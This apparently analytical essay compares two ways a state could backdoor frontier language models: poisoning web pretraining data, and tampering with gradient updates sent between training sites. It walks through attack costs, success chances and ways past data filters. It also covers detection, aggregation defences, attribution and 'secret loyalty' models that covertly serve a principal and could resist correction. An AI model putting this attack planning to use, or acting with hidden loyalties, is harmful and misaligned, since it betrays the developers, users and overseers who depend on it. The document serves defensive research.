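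Encryption uses little of a fast link's capacity. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a packet, which is about 0.8% of a packet the size Shokarev used, or about six gigabits per second on an 800-gigabit connection. Hardware encryption also adds little delay compared with the signal's travel time, which was 245 microseconds over the 50 kilometres of fibre in his test.

Routers that can encrypt such links are also on sale. Each line card in Juniper's test had 36 800-gigabit ports, all with MACsec available. After tuning, the GPUs exchanged data at close to the maximum rate of about 390 gigabits per second. But Shokarev doesn't give a price for MACsec or report whether he had switched it on, so the test doesn't show how much encryption slows training.

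Separate encryption devices could cost much more. If a model has one trillion weights and its gradients use two bytes each, two sites would each have to send the other about two terabytes every step. That takes 20 seconds on a single 800-gigabit connection, or one second on twenty. If the developer put two encryption devices at each end of all twenty connections, it would need 80 devices that can each run at the connection's full speed.

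### Two drafts on links between facilities

NIST's draft, published for comment in July 2026, recognises the danger but proposes no specific remedy. Guo and Tomlinson list training across several data centres as a threat because connecting the sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept traffic or carry out man-in-the-middle attacks. Their recommendations cover only a data centre's computing systems and include monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, and processing data inside protected hardware. Some of these would make endpoints harder to take over, but none deals specifically with the links, for example by setting a minimum standard of encryption or restricting who may hold the keys. The draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines, so NIST may still add such a measure.

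Thiergart's task force goes much further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary design for withstanding the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion per operation. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The design would cut the developer's most sensitive network off from the internet entirely. Where that network spans several facilities, each connection would need at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't be enough to break in. The devices would have to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering.

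Thiergart and colleagues also want to reduce the number of endpoints that are useful to an attacker. AI chips would identify one another cryptographically before exchanging data. The data would stay encrypted until it was inside the chip, so a compromised server or router could not read the gradients or alter them unnoticed. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor. Vendors also generally don't claim that their protections withstand physical attacks.

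The rules are stricter still for machines that hold the most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues put these machines in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to steal the weights. These rules are mainly a defence against theft, but they would also rule out the way developers now train across sites. An update contains a number for every weight, so a link fast enough to carry updates at every step could carry the whole model out just as quickly.

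Under these rules, anything above the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. A pretraining run on ten trillion tokens, in batches of ten million, takes a million steps. With one delivery a day and one exchange per step, it would last more than 2,700 years. The sites would have to train separately for long periods between exchanges, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that they could use reinforcement learning that combines gradients once a day. They accept that their rule might make training across distant sites infeasible and ask for evidence on whether it's necessary. They also leave open whether even several approved encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against a state.

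## How each route could be detected and traced

A developer that suspects a backdoor can search its stored corpus for poisoned documents, but training sites usually don't keep an altered update after using it. The break-in that allowed the tampering may leave traces. Checking updates during training can also expose tampering, but not poisoned documents. If these checks find nothing, the developer can still examine the finished model, where a backdoor looks much the same whichever route was used.

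### What each attack leaves behind

A developer that keeps its training corpus can search it for poisoned documents. For example, if users report that a model behaves strangely whenever they mention a lighthouse, the developer can look for documents that pair lighthouses with that behaviour. The original pages may still be online, and Common Crawl may hold copies even after the attacker takes them down. Anyone can search that archive, so outsiders may find the evidence too.

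Searching the training data for a trigger works best when the trigger is rare, because a string that appears nowhere else will match only poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was a kind of text that turns up in ordinary requests. Searching for it would return mostly unpoisoned documents, so the developer would have to search for the harmful response instead. Developers that rewrite web pages before training also need to keep the originals so they can search them.

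Updates are too large to keep. For a model with a trillion weights, each update takes up two terabytes, so a full log of a million steps from one site would fill two million terabytes. Developers save checkpoints, but the difference between two checkpoints combines the updates from every step in between.

A tamperer also has to break in somewhere. Investigators might find a router with a changed configuration, firmware that doesn't match the manufacturer's version, or logins at odd hours. A skilled intruder will try to erase such traces. Any that remain don't prove that someone altered an update, since a spy who only wanted to steal the weights could leave the same ones.

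### Comparing digests at both ends

A developer can keep a hash of each gradient update instead of the update itself. The sending site computes and signs the hash, and the receiving site computes its own from what arrives. If the two hashes differ, the update changed in transit. A million 32-byte hashes take up 32 megabytes.

Authenticated encryption between routers doesn't expose a change made inside a router before it encrypts the traffic. Digests that the training chips compute would expose this change, but not one made before the chips computed the digest, because both sites would then have matching digests of the same false numbers.

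The sites can also compare digests of their weights after each step, since data parallelism is meant to keep their copies identical. The comparison reveals an altered update that reaches only one site, but not one that reaches every site equally.

### Recomputing a sample of steps

An auditor has to repeat the calculation to catch a gradient that was already false when the chips computed its digest. The auditor takes the weights from before the step and the batch that the site recorded, recomputes the gradient and compares it with the one the site sent. Checking every step would roughly double the computation needed for training. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, rejected a similar scheme, in which every machine repeats the same work, because it removes the benefit of dividing the work.

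Checking a random sample is much cheaper. If an attacker alters k steps and the auditor checks each step with probability p, the chance of checking at least one altered step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker alters 250 steps, an auditor who checks 1% of steps at random has about a 92% chance of checking at least one altered step. The chance falls to about 22% if the auditor checks 0.1% of steps. If the attacker alters 50,000 steps, it is close to 100% even at 0.1%.

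The auditor also has to recognise the alteration. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two untampered runs of a step may not match exactly. An auditor who allows for these differences may miss an alteration of the same size. If the developer's software gives identical results every time, any mismatch is suspicious, though silent data corruption would also cause some mismatches.

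### Proof-of-Training-Steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a form of recomputation that takes less compute. A trainer carries out one step, then reports the new weights, the batch and settings such as the learning rate. The auditor repeats the step from the same starting weights but updates only the model's last layers. The auditor rejects the step if the two versions of those layers differ by more than a threshold set from the variation among the auditor's own honest runs.

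If the auditor updates only the last layers, those layers end a single step with the same weights as if the whole model had been updated, because the text still passes through the whole model and the trainer and auditor start from the same weights. If the trainer takes several steps between checks, the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. In a test with one to four steps between checks, detection got worse as the number of steps increased.

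Seddik and colleagues tested four models of 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters during fine-tuning. A dishonest trainer reported a clean batch but trained on a partly poisoned one, to make the model either refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones. When 10% of the batch was poisoned, checking only the final layer exposed the deception in three of the models. For the fourth, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, that check needed 50% of the batch to be poisoned, although checking a few more layers greatly improved detection.

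At a 10% poisoning rate, the refusal backdoor's attack success rate ranged from 16% to 56% and was highest on the Llama model. Some attacks could therefore have partly succeeded before a check of the final layer alone detected them.

The check was up to three times as fast as the training step. At that speed, checking 1% of steps would add about 0.3% to the compute used for training. The trainer could not avoid detection by secretly running extra poisoned steps, because these moved the weights further from the auditor's. In a test on the smallest model, three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

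The trainer and the auditor need identical hardware, and nobody has tested the method on pretraining or on large models. It also has two weaknesses against tampered updates. An update that imitates one poisoned document in a batch of 2 million tokens represents 0.084% of the batch, less than a hundredth of the smallest share that Seddik and colleagues tested. And an auditor who recomputes only the last layers can't see a change confined to earlier ones. Recomputing every layer would catch such a change but lose most of the savings in computation.

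### Why recomputation misses a poisoned document

An auditor can detect a tampered update by recomputing it from the recorded training data and checking whether the results match. This check doesn't detect poisoned documents, because recomputing the gradient from the same poisoned text gives the same numbers.

In Seddik and colleagues' tests, the auditor caught the poison only because the trainer had lied about the batch. The researchers acknowledge that an attack passes the audit if the trainer truthfully reports the data used in the step. Poison that a developer unknowingly collected from the web would therefore pass, because the developer's records are truthful. Documents that an intruder adds to the stored corpus also pass, unless the developer compares the corpus with a digest made before the intrusion.

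| Check | Update altered on the link | Update altered before the chips compute a digest | Poisoned document from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing digests of gradients | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recomputing all layers of that step | Exposes it if the change is larger than rounding differences | Exposes it if the change is larger than rounding differences | Misses it |
| Searching the stored corpus | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it once someone suspects the trigger or the behaviour |

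### Outvoting a false update

A developer could use Byzantine-robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of false ones, instead of checking the updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no average, plain or weighted, provides this protection. A single false contributor who knows the other updates can make the average come out to any value.

Their alternative, Krum, picks one update that lies close to many of the others. If there are n contributors and at most f of them are false, Krum gives each update gᵢ the score

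s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

and uses the update with the lowest score. Suppose five sites report gradients of 0.37, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.60 for a model with a single weight, and the last one is false. Krum adds up the squared distances from each number to its two nearest neighbours. The score for 0.41 is 0.0005, the lowest of the five, while the score for 0.60 is 0.065. Krum therefore uses 0.41, whereas the average of all five would be 0.442.

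The coordinate-wise median is simpler. For each weight, it takes the middle value among the contributors, which here is also 0.41.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states that Krum's proof requires n to be at least 2f + 3, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number of false ones, so protection against one false contributor requires five in total. The median needs an honest majority, which means at least three contributors. With two sites, neither rule helps. The median of two numbers is their average, so 0.4 and a false 0.6 give 0.5. Counting each site's chips as separate contributors doesn't help either, because an attacker on the link could alter everything one site sends, which is half of the total.

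The proof also requires honest updates to be similar. With five contributors, one of them false, Blanchard and colleagues' condition means that the distance between an honest update and the true gradient must typically be within about 24% of the gradient's length. Larger batches help, because four times as much data halves the typical distance. But Krum uses only one update at each step, so a developer with five equal sites would discard four-fifths of its computation. A variant called MultiKrum combines several updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust, with guarantees never worse than Krum's.

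These rules can weaken a backdoor in practice. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a four-participant test in which the attack success rate was 94.9% with averaging, 49.8% with the median and 6.4% with Krum. This favourable result comes from one small task, and it is not a guarantee because four participants are too few for Krum's proof to apply.

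Robust aggregation rules can also make a model worse when nobody is attacking. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that median aggregation greatly reduced the accuracy of a word-prediction model trained by federated learning. This happened partly because the participants had different kinds of data. A developer can give its sites random shares of the same corpus, which should reduce the problem.

### Small shifts kept up over many steps

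Krum and the median are meant to guard against updates that stand out, but honest updates also differ because each comes from different text. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small, consistent changes can hide within this variation. By controlling 20% of participants, they planted backdoors in small image classifiers without hurting ordinary accuracy, despite defences using Krum, a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out extreme values) or a combination of the two. Their attacker could control either the machines or only the communication between them. One compromised site in a group of five, the smallest that satisfies Krum's requirement, is also 20%, so such a group may still be vulnerable.

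A small, steady shift can matter because it accumulates over time, while honest variation partly cancels out. Suppose the shift is a tenth as large as the typical random variation in one step. After 100 independent steps, the accumulated shift and the accumulated random variation are each about ten times as large as that one-step variation.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any method that ignores past updates can fail against such attacks. It proposes averaging each participant's updates over time before combining them, which reduces the variation among honest updates and makes a persistent shift easier to see. It also limits how far each update can move the result from a reference point. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack that gets around this limit. None of this work tested frontier pretraining.

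### Testing and scanning the finished model

A developer can audit a finished model without training records. The audit starts from the weights, so the developer can use the same tests whether it suspects poisoning or tampering.

Ordinary evaluations are unlikely to find a narrow trigger. If one request in a million would activate a backdoor, an evaluation with 10,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of including such a request. The trigger may also look harmless. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that switches to harmful behaviour when its instructions mention a certain year, and notes that such models can pass standard safety tests.

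TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, studied how to detect backdoors in models after training. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the auditor has clean and backdoored examples to compare, but it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computation.

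A large language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible triggers that are five tokens long. A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, which no list of token sequences would cover. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, and TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The programme's detectors were also less dependable against backdoors that worked less often. In one round on language models, detectors from the top four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly when the attack success rate was above 95%. Evaluators then gave them 12 models with lower success rates, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced detector performance much less. Missing a weak backdoor matters because it can still be useful to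 a state.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching every possible one. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, some of which may repeat the poisoned text. It then extracts recurring fragments and tests how each one affects the model. A working trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal. Inside the model, the trigger's tokens interact mostly with one another rather than with the rest of the prompt.

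The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about once in 18 attempts. The tests covered fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most of the triggers were fixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of defence but can't certify a large frontier model.

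This audit might also work differently on the two attacks, though nobody has tested this. A tampered update that imitates training on a poisoned document could make the model memorise the document, as ordinary poisoning could, but an update that corresponds to no document might leave nothing for the scanner to extract.

### Looking at a model's internal activity

Auditors can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes to recognise when backdoors in 40 language models were active. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random active case above a random inactive one, so guessing would score 50%. The best probe for each backdoor averaged 93.5%.

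The probes averaged 99.8% when the evaluators had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators also needed examples with the trigger to train these probes, which an auditor usually lacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier probes that scored above 99% with generic examples that didn't contain the trigger, though these were also tested on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

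*LLM Forensics* (2026) separates the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into individual features. When the researchers knew the trigger, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not always control the behaviour, so a developer who finds one may still not know how to switch the backdoor off.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger. The auditor takes a second model that they assume is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is very unlikely to be among these, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they differ most.

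Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and triggered prompts stood out clearly in all of them. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so it matters more that related prompts also stood out. One backdoor activated only when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general showed the largest difference on one of two measures, so an auditor would have known where to look. The researchers also tried training this backdoor to evade their detector, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

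The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects, so an auditor would be unlikely to find it this way. The suspect models also had only 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. A frontier developer might struggle to find a clean model for comparison, because its earlier models may have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

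The method doesn't rely on memorised poison, so it could also work for backdoors planted through tampered updates. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Identifying the attacker

Once an audit finds a backdoor, the developer can try to trace its source. Training documents that pair the trigger with the behaviour suggest poisoning, while a recorded update that does not match its recorded batch suggests tampering. If the developer finds neither, someone may have changed the training code or a checkpoint, or the records may be incomplete.

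An apparent backdoor may also have no attacker behind it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", false shortcuts that work like triggers. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows show them in fields. Such shortcuts caused false alarms throughout TrojAI, and an accused state could cite them in its defense.

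Investigators may be able to trace poisoned pages to accounts, domain registrations and hosting companies. But a state can use false names or hire someone else to publish the pages. The author might also be a prankster, a researcher or an opponent of AI. Even strong evidence that a page caused the backdoor may do little to identify who paid for it.

Altering updates on a private network requires a break-in, which is much harder to explain as a prank than poisoning pretraining data. Fewer groups could do it, so investigators would start with a shorter list of suspects. They might also recognise tools or infrastructure from earlier operations. After the Salt Typhoon case, a state that tampered with updates would expect a public accusation. It could still deny responsibility, especially if its accusers kept their best evidence secret.

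What the backdoor does may help investigators trace the attacker. If it makes an agent download a program from an address the attacker controls, investigators can follow that address whether the backdoor came from tampered updates or poisoned pretraining data. They have no such address to follow if the backdoor only makes the model write insecure code.

### What discovery costs each side

To be certain of removing a backdoor, a developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and train again from there. If poisoned documents were scattered through pretraining, this could mean repeating almost the whole run, because the first of 250 randomly placed documents appears on average after 0.4% of it.

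If an attacker tampers with updates only near the end of pretraining, the developer may not have to roll back as far. If every altered step falls in the last tenth of the run, the developer can repeat that tenth and then all of post-training. But it has to know when the tampering started. By recomputing a sample of steps, it may find a false update but miss the first one, so a cautious developer might go back to before the intrusion began. If it can't date the intrusion, it might have to start the run again.

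Training the backdoor out is cheaper but less certain. Reese and colleagues call it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a specialised form of training improved removal even when the trigger was unknown, but only in the models that researchers tested.

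A state may lose little more than some websites and accounts if its poisoned pages are discovered. If a developer discovers tampering with updates, the state could lose its access to the network, and other potential victims could start looking for the same tools. The state could also face sanctions or retaliation for the break-in, even if nobody can prove that the altered updates planted a working backdoor.

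## Which route a capable state would prefer

A state with no access to a developer's systems can only poison the training data. A state that has broken in can usually do something easier than altering updates, such as changing the stored data, the training code or the finished weights. Update tampering is the best choice mainly for an attacker who can change unprotected traffic between sites but can't break into the sites themselves.

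The evidence for these judgements is uneven. In the table below, "measured" means someone has tested or observed the point, and "inferred" means it follows from arithmetic or related cases.

| | Data poisoning | Update tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Measured: outsiders have got junk text into an open training corpus | Inferred: the attacker needs unencrypted traffic between sites, or an endpoint |
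| Cost | Inferred: getting 250 documents through the filters fits an OC4 budget, but a harmful agent action may need far more | Unknown: nobody has published the price of an operation against a training link |
| Stealth | Inferred: the documents stay in the corpus, but are hard to tie to a state | Inferred: the altered updates usually disappear, but the break-in may leave traces and is harder to deny |
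| Reliability | Measured in models of up to 7 billion parameters, unknown in frontier models | Unknown: the experiments attacked small models, mostly during fine-tuning |

### Reliability as a chain of three chances

Reliability is the product of three chances:

reliability = P(enters training) × P(model learns it) × P(survives post-training)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. To enter training, a poisoner must get enough documents past the filters, while a tamperer must reach the updates and alter enough of them. The formula leaves out the chance that the developer finds the backdoor before release.

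The attacker also has to decide what counts as success, since a backdoor that rarely works may still be useful if its trigger comes up often enough.

Here is an example in which every input is invented:

| | Enters training | Model learns it | Survives post-training | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Update tampering | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

The tamperer gets better odds in the second and third columns because they can choose which steps to alter and aren't limited to changes that a document could produce. Whether this helps in practice is untested. With these numbers poisoning is more than twice as reliable, but changing a single assumption can reverse the ranking:

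| Changed assumption | Data poisoning | Update tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The state can already alter an unencrypted link, so tampering enters training 60% of the time | 6% | 15% |
| The developer paraphrases all web text, so poison enters training 20% of the time | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| The backdoor needs much more poison, so the model learns it from documents 10% of the time | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Backdoors from tampering survive post-training only as often as those from documents | 6% | 1.5% |

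Tampering overtakes poisoning once its chance of entering training rises above 24%. That chance depends mostly on what the attacker can already reach.

A state can also try poisoning more than once. Ten independent campaigns, each with a 6% chance of success, would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Real campaigns wouldn't be independent, since filters that reject a kind of text once will probably reject it again, so the true chance would be lower. Repeating a break-in is harder, because a failed attempt may expose the tools used.

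### Four starting positions

An attacker with no foothold can't touch the updates, but can publish poisoned documents and wait for a developer to train on them. Post-training data would be a better target than pretraining data, because it is used later in training and there is much less of it. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of it comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, though there are exceptions such as feedback from ordinary users. Developers also buy data from outside suppliers, and Banerjee and Aarne want more research into how a supplier could prove that its data is intact. A supplier may be easier to break into than a frontier developer, in which case poisoning its data could work better than either of the main routes.

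If a state can alter traffic between training sites but lacks the encryption keys, authenticated encryption would prevent it from tampering with updates, leaving it to poison the pretraining data by publishing documents. If the link is unencrypted, the state can tamper with updates, but gradients may not be the best target. Sites that train together also need copies of the same data and code, and may send each other checkpoints. If these files cross the same unprotected link, altering one file once would be simpler than working out hundreds of changes to gradients. A developer can prevent this by checking each file against a hash obtained through a separate, trusted channel. Update tampering is therefore most attractive when the developer verifies its files but leaves its gradients unprotected.

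**Control of an endpoint.** An attacker who controls only a router has much the same choices as an attacker on an unencrypted link. An attacker who controls a training server can reach the stored corpus, the training code and the checkpoints, all of which are easier to use than gradients. Banerjee and Aarne are also concerned about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a backdoored model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The attacker could test the backdoor before using it, which neither poisoning nor tampering allows. If the swap came after post-training, the backdoor wouldn't have to survive it. But the attacker would probably have to steal the real weights first, and a developer that signs its checkpoints and verifies them before release should catch the swap.

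An attacker with this much access might still prefer to publish poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional case in which Chinese operatives steal pretraining engineers' credentials, study the company's filters and then publish poisoned code that will pass them. The operatives change nothing inside the company, so checks on its stored data and code find nothing wrong. In the invented numerical example, raising the poison's chance of entering training from 50% to 90% would raise its reliability from 6% to 10.8%.

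A recruited insider who prepares post-training data could add poisoned examples directly. Banerjee and Aarne think this may succeed more often than poisoning the web, because an insider can examine the filters and prepare data to pass them. They also suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data. They give no evidence for this, and Google describes its instruction data as carefully vetted. A recruited network engineer could make update tampering possible by supplying keys or access to routers. But a state that can choose whom to recruit would do better with someone who works on the data, the code or the release of models.

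In the last two cases, a third option usually beats both routes.

### The case for data poisoning

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity*, published in June 2026, names pretraining data and post-training data as the two primary ways to sabotage or subvert a model. It includes pretraining data because the attacker needs no access to the company. But it also says that the attacker has little control over the outcome, and calls the method a "spray and pray" operation. Pretraining data therefore ranks highly because it is easy to attack, rather than because such attacks have a measured record of success against frontier models. The paper's one real-world example, the backdoor that Pliny the Liberator claims to have placed in DeepSeek R1, is unproven.

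Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned text to plant a backdoor. In their example, a developer trains a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, and its filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to publish about 250,000 poisoned documents to get 250 through, and those 250,000 would make up only 0.00029% of the corpus.

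That is convincing for a backdoor that 250 documents can plant. But Hu and colleagues' strongest result, an agent that ran a malicious command, took about 500,000 short documents. To get that many past the same filter, the attacker would have to publish 500 million, or about 0.1% of the corpus. A state would struggle to publish that many unnoticed.

Banerjee and Aarne give other attacks a lower priority because they consider them easier to detect. As examples of direct changes to weights, they mention setting some weights to zero and adding random noise. The zeros are easy to see, and noise makes the model's errors jump between one checkpoint and the next. But both changes damage the model, whereas an attacker who wants a backdoor will try to preserve ordinary performance. Ersoy and colleagues largely managed this when they changed a model's weights in small portions. Banerjee and Aarne's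 reasons for ranking weight changes low therefore don't apply to the most worrying ones, which plant a backdoor without causing obvious damage.

The paper doesn't list tampering with the updates that sites exchange among its attacks. The closest attack it mentions is planting bugs in training infrastructure to slow AI development, which it calls quite plausible but leaves out of scope. Its ranking is good evidence that specialists take data poisoning seriously, but it doesn't show whether poisoning is a better route than update tampering, because the paper didn't compare the two.

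A better argument for poisoning comes from their account of what holds states back. Even a rich state has a limited stock of zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers) and may not want to use them up on a doubtful project. Publishing documents uses up no exploits and carries less risk of retaliation. A state could reasonably start a poisoning campaign that it expects to fail, because it would lose so little by failing.

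### The case for tampering with updates

Tampering with updates affects one developer's model, but poisoned public documents can end up in any developer's training data. Developers in different countries collect much of the same web, so text that Chinese operatives publish for an American company's crawler could also reach Chinese models. A narrow trigger limits the harm because the backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears. But anyone who finds the documents may learn the trigger, and a rival state could then use it against models in the attacker's own country. The attacker could tell domestic developers which pages to exclude, but each warning would reveal the operation to more people.

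The wide reach of poisoned web pages can also help the attacker. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a blog post from May 2026, Banerjee argues that a customer can have models from several companies check one another's work, because a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This holds for update tampering but is less safe to assume for poisoned web pages, which could plant the same backdoor in several companies' models at once.

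Tampering with updates also bypasses data filters and lets the attacker choose when to act, but other kinds of intrusion offer similar advantages. An attacker who adds documents to the stored corpus after filtering, or changes the training code, also targets only one developer, avoids the web filters and has some control over timing. The only advantage specific to update tampering is that it need not leave an altered file for the developer to find.

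However, the attacker needs access that a well-protected link would prevent, and has no public demonstration to copy. The lack of a demonstration may matter less to a state than to outside observers, because a state with an OC5 budget could privately run the missing pretraining experiment on its own machines. It would still have to guess how well the result carries over to a larger model trained with software it has never seen.

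### From a simple trigger to a secret loyalty

A state might want more from a model than one fixed response. A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describes models that advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government or a company executive, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which data poisoning creates loyal AI systems that help someone seize power.

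The best evidence on how hard this is comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user had already shown extreme views in that direction. The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. Many were counterexamples in which the user wasn't extreme or a different politician was involved, and the model refused.

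All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user gave no signs meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed sentence. It worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty took more than 60 times as much data. But at about 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also went off on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and this fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. If the attacker needs a backdoor that rarely goes off without its trigger, the loyalty took roughly four times as much data. They didn't look for the smallest dataset that would have produced the loyalty.

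Larger models might need less training data to learn the backdoor. A frontier model can already identify a government and describe its goals, so the training would only have to make it act on that information. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes on the same data and got the same activation rate for each, so their results don't show whether larger models need less.

No one has tested whether a loyalty would need 60,000 documents in pretraining too. If it did, and 4% of published documents survived filtering, the attacker would have to publish 1.5 million. A state could publish that many, but the documents would all favour the same principal, which would give a suspicious reader something to search for.

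Lamerton and Roger had a commercial AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. They call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence, which seems fair for a fine-tuning dataset. But a random sample of 100 documents from a web corpus of ten billion would almost never contain one of the 60,000 poisoned ones, so the monitor would have to read nearly everything. Banerjee and Aarne add that newer methods can hide the poison from an AI judge that knows exactly how the attack works.

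Testing the finished models worked much worse. Five standard ways of questioning them never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor instead knew whom the models were loyal to, the best method succeeded 17% of the time on one model, and most methods found little or nothing.

This may be partly because the loyalty was fragile. An automated auditor that knew both the principal and the activating condition got the three main models to show the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations. In versions where ordinary conversations diluted the poison, the loyalty almost never appeared under automated auditing. A state would want a sturdier loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger think better data could produce.

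They also did no further training after planting the loyalty, so they didn't test the last factor in the reliability chain, whether the loyalty survives later training. Banerjee's post treats later training as a serious obstacle. If an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months may remove it unless the model has also learned to resist correction. The end of training is therefore the best time to plant one, but developers keep training models after release, so even a loyalty planted then may not last.

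Banerjee is less worried about a loyalty spreading into behaviour the attacker didn't want. Other researchers have seen narrow training cause this kind of spread, but it didn't happen in the two experiments on loyalties that he cites. Among several advantages he thinks defenders have over attackers, one is that auditors can test for each possible principal, because only about 25 deserve high priority and there are at most about 2,000 even counting every insider with access to training. Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that knowing the principal isn't enough, because the auditor also has to find the situation that activates the loyalty. They consider a brute-force search over principals and situations impractical.

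The preferred route depends on the goal. For a simple trigger with a simple response, poisoned web pages are the obvious choice. Making an agent take a harmful action may require so many poisoned documents that a state would look for a way to add them after filtering. To instil a loyalty, poisoning post-training data is better than either main route, because it comes late in training and the attacker can include counterexamples that keep the behaviour hidden. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that web poisoning is precise enough to produce a sophisticated loyalty. Tampering with pretraining updates has the same weakness as poisoning pretraining data, because all of post-training comes afterwards. Tampering with updates would suit a loyalty better if developers began to spread post-training across sites too.

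Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI systems can automate AI research. He thinks attackers will wait until then, because a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. If he is right, a state that wants a loyal model will rely mostly on insiders rather than on altered updates or poisoned web pages.

### Whether AI makes intrusion cheaper

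Breaking in is probably the most expensive part of update tampering, and poisoning doesn't require it. Cheaper hacking should therefore help tampering more.

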